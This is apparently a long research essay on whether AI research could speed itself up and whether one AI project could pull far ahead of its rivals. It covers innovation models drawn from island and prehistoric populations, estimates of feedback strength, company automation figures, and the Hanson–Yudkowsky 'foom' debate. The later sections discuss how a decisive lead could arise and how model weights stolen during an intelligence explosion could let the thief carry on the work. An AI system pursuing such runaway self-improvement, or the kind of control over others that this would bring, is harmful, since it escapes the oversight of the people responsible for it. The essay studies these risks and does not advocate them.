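Islands offer more cases than the five regions do. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) counted the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups, and the working parts of those tools, around the time of early European contact. In an example from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap as sixteen. Groups with more people had more tools and more complicated ones. Hawaii was by far the largest group, with 275,000 people. The islanders fished in similar seas and shared ancestors, so differences in environment are a less likely explanation than they are for whole continents. But ten groups is a very small sample, and Kline and Boyd could class each group's contact with other islands only as low or high.

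Collard's team found the same pattern in 40 small farming and herding societies. According to *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. The risk of running short of food didn't explain the differences.

Most studies of hunter-gatherers don't support an effect of population size. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight that tested it against at least one other explanation, and only the two just described supported it. Four others found that tool kits depended only on environmental risk, since people make more specialised tools when a failed hunt would put them in danger.

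Henrich and colleagues objected that most of the negative results come from groups that weren't isolated. If a group of 300 people trades with all its neighbours, its tool kit reflects the whole region's inventions, and its own size should hardly matter. One data set treated nine neighbouring Shoshone groups in western North America as separate societies, although they intermarried and held rituals together. The population figures were also unreliable. One source put the North Foothills Yokuts of California at 360 people, and another put them at 3,900.

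That objection is sound, and Kremer made the same point about Belgium. The objection also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can attribute almost any negative result to unmeasured contact.

Dwight Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) describes two groups, the Polar Inuit and the Inuit of Angmagssalik in eastern Greenland, that had complex hunting equipment although only a few hundred people in each could learn from one another. According to Henrich's table, so few learners can keep only fairly simple skills. Either Inuit equipment was easier to copy than it looks, or people take much more care over a skill when their lives depend on it. The example is stronger evidence against a fixed minimum size than against Kremer's ranking, because a group can keep making a good harpoon without being able to invent one quickly.

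Larger societies also have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets more practice than a farmer who sometimes works metal. Vaesen and colleagues point this out and treat it as a rival to Henrich's explanation. Which explanation is right makes little difference to how large a closed system must be, since a bigger society would have the advantage either way.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden contact. Henrich and colleagues describe one in which groups learned to make both a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more. Smaller groups were much more likely to lose the complex one. However, in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), paper planes flew farther over successive generations when people could study one earlier participant's plane, but not when they could study two or four. The extra planes may have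 overloaded their memories. A larger population therefore provides more ideas, but learners have to be able to use them.

### What carries over to AI

AI differs from people most in how it is copied. Henrich notes that if learners copied perfectly, m and s would both be zero. Nobody would lose a skill, so a project with one stored copy of an AI could preserve everything the AI can do. A newly trained successor may do worse than the old model at some tasks, but the project can keep both. So the kind of minimum size that may have affected Tasmania hardly applies to AI. But with m and s at zero, Henrich's equation also gives no progress, because all improvement in his model comes from variation between the copies. A closed AI project has to produce new ideas by research and experiment instead.

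Isolated societies lacked other people's goods as well as their ideas, whereas an innovation-closed company can still buy goods. A lack of materials, animals or trade caused some of the smaller regions' problems, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm of being closed to ideas alone.

An AI project could assemble a large population quickly. Four thousand Tasmanians living for 10,000 years add up to 40 million years of life. A million AI copies working at ten times human speed would match that in four years. Kremer's estimates of world population between 10,000 BC and 1500 add up to roughly 580 billion years of life, which would take the same copies 58,000 years. But people spent very little of that time improving their methods. If they spent a thousandth of it that way, the copies would need 58 years to match that work, and they would start with everything people have already discovered.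 A small project running a hundred copies at the same speed would need 10,000 times as long.

Kremer assumed that people were equally inventive everywhere, so his ranking is evidence that size helps when everyone searches for ideas in much the same way. It doesn't rule out a small project that has found a far more productive kind of AI, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind.

Too little variety may be a bigger problem for AI than too few copies. Kremer's inventors each had their own chance of finding something, but a million copies of one model may keep trying the same things, as Trammell's point about shared blind spots suggests. If they produce only as much variety as a thousand independent thinkers, their rate of invention would fall a thousandfold in Kremer's model, while the gain from searching would fall only by about half in Henrich's, because the logarithm of a thousand is half that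 of a million. Deliberate research could resemble either model, depending on whether progress requires many different discoveries or repeated improvement of the best one.

A closed company could try to create more variety itself by letting teams of AIs work apart for a while and then pooling their results. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models a similar process in populations that develop separately and then exchange migrants, who make further inventions by combining what each group knows. If every team of AIs started from the same model, the teams would probably remain more alike than separate laboratories, so the company might have to train several quite different models. That takes more compute, which would favour a large company over a small project. Trammell's proposed experiment could measure the benefit if it also compared copies of a single model with a mixture of several.

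## How strong the feedback is in AI research today

Prehistoric populations are at best a loose guide to AI research, but AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own work. The evidence that AI writes most of a company's code is much stronger than the evidence that the company's research would keep speeding up with no extra people or chips. AI could write most of the code without speeding up the research, and even if it did speed it up, the acceleration might not sustain itself.

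### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues used their feedback-loop condition to estimate how close AI research is to accelerating by itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration sustains itself if one more ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

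The threshold comes from three factors, whose product must exceed 1:

| Factor | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort | About 1 |
| Capability response | ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient | About 6.5 |
| Research response | Proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point | Unknown, perhaps 0.09 |

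With returns of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the research response has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for progress to speed up. To gain one ECI point from better algorithms alone, a company has to make them roughly 15% more efficient. Finding those improvements uses up easy ideas, and when returns are 1, research effort must rise by about 15% to keep progress at its old pace. If the better AI adds more effort than that, progress speeds up.

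Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual research response at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

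At 9%, the product of the three factors is just under 0.6, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as required. The calculation leaves out the slower loops in which AI earns money that buys more chips, so it applies only to a company working with the chips it has.

### How solid the three factors are

Returns to research depend heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year and that research effort does too, which gives returns of exactly 1. But they also list other estimates of progress in efficiency, and each one implies a different threshold:

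| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied returns to research | Research response needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training of small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they used) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

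With a growth rate of ten times a year, the 9% estimate would be above the threshold, and AI research would already be accelerating by itself. So the conclusion that it isn't depends on which published growth rate we choose.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. The number of staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on what the companies spend on running AI systems that do research, so they assumed this spending was still small. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share is now large, research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the returns to it are lower.

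The capability response is the best measured of the three. It comes from comparing many models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them, and the relationship has been close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. Using it here requires assuming that halving the computing needed through a better algorithm is worth as much as doubling the chips. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests this isn't quite true, because many past discoveries help large training runs much more than small ones.

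In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until the company had bigger computers to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because their machines kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small machines, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

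The research response has by far the weakest evidence of the factors. Its only direct source is a survey in which people estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The survey also accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16-point capability gain don't correspond exactly.

Even if the fourfold estimate is accurate, it overstates the effect on research, because research needs chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model went on researchers' salaries. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive raises that effort only about 1.6-fold. Spread over 16 points, this is about 3% per point, far below the threshold.

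An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 of the 16 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

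Foom describes another way to estimate the research response, based on spending. Studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI workers. How much this adds to research depends on how much AI workers contribute to it, which a company's spending on them should roughly reflect. If they account for a tenth of the research budget, one more point adds at most 3% to research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, they would have to account for more than half of the budget, even at the favourable end of the range. The studies are several years old, but the calculation shows how much more central to research AI would have to become before the loop could close.

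More spending on AI workers might not help much yet. METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model that Trammell proposed for his experiment on teams of AIs. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of additional speed and kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence.

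All of these estimates describe the field, or companies that draw on the field's ideas. Applying them to an innovation-closed company assumes that its own research would yield the same returns without access to everyone else's papers.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

The 3% figure assumed that labour keeps a fixed share of research effort, however cheap AI makes it. Whether this assumption overstates or understates the feedback depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips limits how fast research can go, however much labour is added. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ from the behaviour of leading AI companies.

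They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a company chooses its mix of people and chips partly by price. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with chips will shift strongly towards chips, and one that can't will barely change its mix. They estimate σ from the size of this shift.

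They made the estimate in two ways:

| What researchers need | Estimated σ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | More researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips |
| Experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs | −0.10, statistically no different from zero | More researchers add nothing without more experiments |

The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A given amount of computing became much cheaper, and companies used far more of it per employee. If computing power is what matters, they were switching to the cheaper input, as we'd expect when one can replace the other. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. If these experiments are what matter, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that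 was becoming more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, software progress could explode with a fixed supply of chips only if it could also explode with a fixed human staff, which they consider fairly implausible. So the likelihood of a software intelligence explosion depends on which definition of an experiment is more accurate, and their data aren't enough to determine which.

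The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The estimate based on large experiments measures the number of possible experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so the assumption fixes that number at the same value for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

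The more optimistic estimate is also fragile. Changing how the price of computing is calculated lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. That is too close to 1 to say with confidence whether the true value is above or below 1, but it is well below what easy substitution would imply.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure σ directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. AI workers would make this cheaper, since a company can give one team a hundred times as many without hiring anyone. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

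Spending patterns at least show that companies value experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that about a tenth of this went to the final training runs for models it released or announced around that time, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Most of the rest went to experiments, and some went to generating training data and to models that OpenAI never released. The total relies on figures that investors saw before the year was over, and on Epoch's guess about how OpenAI spread some of the costs over time.

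The pattern also holds at two smaller Chinese companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The figure for OpenAI was 9.6%. These are shares of money, not of calculations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

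A company that spends heavily on experiments has few chips in reserve. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on running models for its users. Even if it had cut off all of those users and skipped every final training run, it could have raised its spending on experiments and other research by only about half. High spending doesn't prove that experiments are a bottleneck, though, since companies might run so many only because good researchers are even harder to get.

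### What the companies count

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the share of its research that AI does. Its R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

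By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work, and no outsider has checked the result.

The rise is striking, even allowing for some error in the ratings, but the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Suppose a company that used to do 100 tasks a month now has AI lead 35 more that it wouldn't have bothered with before. AI then leads 26% of the work, although the original 100 tasks go no faster. If AI instead took over 26 of the original tasks completely and left people free for the other 74, the work could go about 35% faster. The index can't distinguish between these cases,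 because AI's share is 26% in both.

A count of AI workers has the same weakness. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. That is also the number of researchers in Hall's thought experiment, in which AIs replaced an entire field. But Anthropic's agents clearly don't do the work of 30,000 scientists, or the company's progress would have become unrecognisable.

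OpenAI's (2026) *Research acceleration* announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Like Anthropic, OpenAI relied on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs help that often can still save a great deal of time, but it couldn't replace OpenAI's staff.

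The effect appears to shrink as the measure gets closer to research progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff reported becoming about four times as productive. Yet Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These figures are consistent with one another. Extra lines of code may be less valuable than earlier ones, and people must still check them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code once took half of an engineer's time and AI now does 80% of it, the engineer can work about 1.7 times as fast, before counting the extra reviewing. Research also needs chips, so it speeds up less than the staff do.

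Surveys elsewhere give smaller numbers. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The writer and investor Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

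METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but a large share of an acceleration can still be a small amount. If a company's pace rose by 30%, for example, an 80% share would be 24 percentage points.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track broader measures, such as the share of their research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. That figure would help replace the calibration's guesses about how large a part AI workers play.

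### Research questions without an answer key

Independent tests can show what AI agents do when they run a whole research project on their own. Most such tests give agents a problem with a score that a computer can check, such as making a training run faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test the parts of research that have no automatic score. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The papers weren't public when the experiments ran, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

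One question concerned the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

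Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on unfamiliar data scored 1. The reviewers criticised badly motivated experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and unclear writing. One agent tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data from a model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work.

The agents did all the engineering, however. They read the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to repair a fault in the software around the agents, to extend the deadline and to ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

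The agents mostly failed at judgment. Their early ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to rethink the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of AI labour didn't hold them back.

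Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the persona or tabular-data task with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore less likely to be due to a fault in one set-up, but newer models could still do better.

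The most recent evidence is from November 2026, when Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest ECI scores of any model. Epoch studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI. The result is still a reason for caution about the calibration, which assumes that a higher ECI score translates into more research effort.

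How much these failures matter for self-improvement depends on how much of AI research requires open-ended judgment. An AI that could never write a good conference paper might still keep improving training code. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development requires such judgment and how much consists of steadily improving a known score. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration plausible, in which AI gets rapidly better at finding more efficient algorithms but not at most other work.

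Such a loop would need no outside ideas as long as the improvements kept coming. But METR's agents ran out of improvements quickly, and somebody then had to find a new direction. For now, people have their clearest advantage in that part of research, so a company that dismissed its researchers would probably get a burst of optimisation followed by a slowdown.

### More chips every year

Even if a company's progress doubled next year, that wouldn't show that its research could accelerate by itself, because the company would also have many more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The faster progress could come from the additional chips, AI systems doing research, new hires or ideas that other laboratories published.

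A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts "closing the loop", when agents might build and train models themselves, at an unspecified date in the future. It describes today's agents as able to run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

A company could test for self-sustaining acceleration on a small scale by keeping one team's staff and compute fixed for a year while letting it use each new model it builds. The team could not use models built elsewhere in the company, because the improvement would then come from the rest of the company and its growing stock of chips. If the team's algorithms improved by a larger percentage each month than the month before, and kept doing so after the easy gains ran out, the team's feedback would be above the threshold.

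## Whether one project can pull away from the rest

A company whose research passed such a test could keep speeding up on its own, but its rivals might be speeding up too, or copying its discoveries. Whether it pulled away would depend on how large single advances are and how quickly they spread. A company could get far ahead of everybody if it made one discovery that multiplied an AI's abilities and stayed secret for months, whereas laboratories would advance together if progress came from thousands of small discoveries that they all soon shared.

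### What Hanson and Yudkowsky predicted

Yudkowsky expected a handful of deep insights to take AI from below the human level to far above it. He once put the number at about ten, and thought one or two important ones might be enough. Hanson expected a few large insights among many small ones, in keeping with his account of Engelbart.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson said the answer depends on how "lumpy" progress is. He measured the size of research advances by how often other papers cite them, and said that in every field the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. He granted that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the past 70 years of computing. Examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could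 change his mind.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether improvements would spread from one AI to another. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to be too different to share them. He thought that even two AIs of the same design that had each learned about apples would store their knowledge in forms the other couldn't read. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in a wide variety of styles and then converge, so sharing would get easier as AI designs became more alike.

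A review posted on LessWrong in 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, went through the debate and scored the predictions that later events had tested:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky so far |
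| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without the knowledge people have accumulated? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few insights or many? | A few | Many | Hanson on one reading, Yudkowsky on another |

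The reviewer concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better". Yudkowsky's prediction about computing power was very far from what happened. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Modern deep learning took off in 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet ran mostly old methods on graphics chips.

Several commenters disputed the verdicts on sharing. They pointed out that companies usually train each new language model from scratch, and that copying the changes from one trained network into another would normally ruin the second network. They took Yudkowsky to mean improvements inside a trained mind, while the reviewer had counted improvements to the general design. Others replied that researchers can average two networks that started from the same early training, or train one network on another's answers.

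The reviewer's reading is more useful today for judging who can pull away. The improvements that give an AI company its lead are mostly training methods and designs, which also work at other companies because nearly all of them now build the same kind of network. Yudkowsky's reading would become more important if an AI improved itself through changes to its own network that nobody could describe in a paper.

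The record on the size of advances is more mixed than the score suggests. Hanson liked Cyc because he thought AI learns slowly when it knows little, so people would have to enter a lot of knowledge by hand. Instead, fairly simple networks acquired broad abilities from training. One commenter judged that Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on how general AI designs would be, and that Hanson had one on the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

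### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looks for sudden jumps in other technologies. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The group measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. It called a jump large if it amounted to at least a century of progress, and robust if it clearly broke with the trend.

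Ten events produced large, robust jumps. The biggest was the atomic bomb, which put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. Even in this selected group, such jumps supplied only about 14% of the progress in an average trend, which supports Hanson's view.

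The study found no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress in either of its two AI trends, which were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet appeared. This is weak evidence, because the AlexNet comparison had only two years of earlier results and chess ratings compress large gains in strength.

The causes of the jumps may be more informative than their number. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that some came from steady progress passing a threshold. The first aeroplanes flew at about the speed of a fast ocean liner, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic. By the time one could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The speed record for the crossing therefore jumped by about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate, even though aircraft had improved gradually.

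AI research might have a threshold of this kind. A system that can do 95% of a research project still has to wait for people to do the rest, while one that can do all of it can work day and night, in as many copies as the available chips can run. A project's pace could therefore jump even if its AI improved smoothly. But a threshold doesn't by itself produce a single winner. Several teams were preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919 because aircraft had improved for all of them. If the leading AI companies are as close together as those teams were, they would reach the threshold soon after one another.

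A large jump also does not always bring power. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. It ran at a loss and ended up laying telegraph cable. The atomic bomb brought far more power, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a jump depends on the trend people expected. Against a steady exponential trend, the ship came about 400 years early. But the growth in warship size had been accelerating, and against that accelerating trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. An advance that would be astonishing in a slow field might give its owner only a brief lead in one that was already speeding up.

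### A few large advances that need large computers

Researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train language models by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which algorithms were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

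Most of the tested improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gives about 22-fold, but a model with all of the improvements was only about eight times as efficient as the older design used for comparison.

Two changes, unlike the others, brought larger benefits in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

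| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at the computing levels of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The Transformer alone accounts for 72% of this total on a logarithmic scale, and the two changes together account for 88%. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare design changes.

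This supports Yudkowsky's view on the size of advances. The Transformer is the kind of example Hanson asked for in 2019, a single innovation that made a big difference. But it doesn't favour a small project, because for training runs a million times smaller than those of 2023, the total gain from all of these algorithms may be only about 20-fold. A group with a modest cluster could have invented the Transformer and seen little benefit from it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some ideas might look harmful in small tests and help only in large ones, so a group without large computers could discard an idea it needed.

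The 2023 figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a small error in the measured slopes would change the figures greatly. The experiments also leave out improved training data and later reasoning methods. The contrast between a few large gains and many small ones is more reliable than the exact multiples.

The Transformer shows that a very large advance need not produce a runaway leader. At the computing levels of 2017, it improved models about as much as 77 times the computing power would have. The computing power used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so a company that had kept the design secret could have gained the equivalent of three years' growth, provided nobody else found it. But researchers at Google published it that year, and other companies built on it before it could produce a big lead.

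### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how fast abilities spread today. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher. Epoch earlier estimated an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025.

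Other comparisons give lags of between three and seven months:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| The open model GLM-5.2 on another general index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Open models on tests of hacking and cyber defence, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open models on working out furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

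The first figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the second and third from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the last from another Epoch AI comparison.

Epoch gives two reasons why four months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their strongest models, so outsiders may be comparing open models with the companies' older models.

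The leader's nearest rival is usually closer than this. Epoch AI also tracked which model had the highest score on its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and each typically held it for about seven weeks.

This count exaggerates how often the lead changes. It includes every higher score, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and it includes cases where a company overtakes itself. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company stayed in front for more than six months. Still, no company has held a lead of this kind that kept growing.

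### What a lead is worth

Suppose that two projects follow the same path, with one a time t behind the other, and that the ability of their AI doubles every D. The leader is then

2<sup>t/D</sup>

times ahead. The same lead in time can mean very different things, depending on how fast both projects are growing:

| Doubling time, D | Seven weeks ahead | Four months ahead | Seven months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
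| 1 year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 3 times | 16 times | 128 times |
| 1 week | 128 times | about 130,000 times | about a billion times |

The second row is close to the present, since effective compute grows about tenfold a year and so doubles in a little under four months. A follower four months behind has about half the leader's effective compute. That gives the leader a useful commercial advantage but won't let it overpower the rest. A modest lead becomes decisive only if growth is already very fast.

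The leader must also keep up that growth for as long as the lag lasts. If a company that had been doubling every four months began doubling every week, on the first day it would still be only twice as far along as its follower. Four weeks later it would be about 27 times as far along. To reach 130,000 times, it would need 17 weekly doublings in a row. If it ran out of improvements after ten doublings, the follower could catch up a few months later. The lead would then matter only if the company had used those months to gain a lasting advantage, such as control of the chip supply.

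The calculation assumes that the lag stays fixed in calendar time, but it could shrink or grow. It would stay roughly fixed if followers had to wait for things that AI can't speed up much, such as chip deliveries or a long series of safety tests. It would shrink if the followers' own AI helped them copy faster. For example, a follower that stayed one doubling behind would always have half the leader's ability, and with weekly doublings it would be only a week late. The lag could grow if the leader stopped releasing its products, because followers have so far been able to use, study and imitate leaders' products.

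### How advances get out

Advances pass between AI projects in several ways. Published papers explain methods to everyone at once. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, including which ideas failed and how to keep a large training run from going wrong. Secrecy rules can slow both, but researchers who leave still remember what they learned.

Distillation is the training of one model on another's answers. It lets a follower imitate the leader's model with only ordinary access to the product, without knowing how the leader made it. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* called it the dominant approach among hobbyists, who were using GPT-4's answers to improve small open models. Distillation brings a follower close to an existing model but doesn't show how to build the next one, so the copy will soon be out of date if the leader's AI is improving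 every week.

Theft could close the gap much faster. A trained model's parameters are stored in a computer file, and anyone who steals that file has the finished model. Someone who stole an ordinary company's software would still lack its engineers, but in an intelligence explosion the model also does the research, so the thief could continue the work with as many copies as its own chips could run. A thief with few chips would fall behind again, while a government with large data centres might not. A project that hoped to win by secrecy would therefore need very good security when its model was most valuable.

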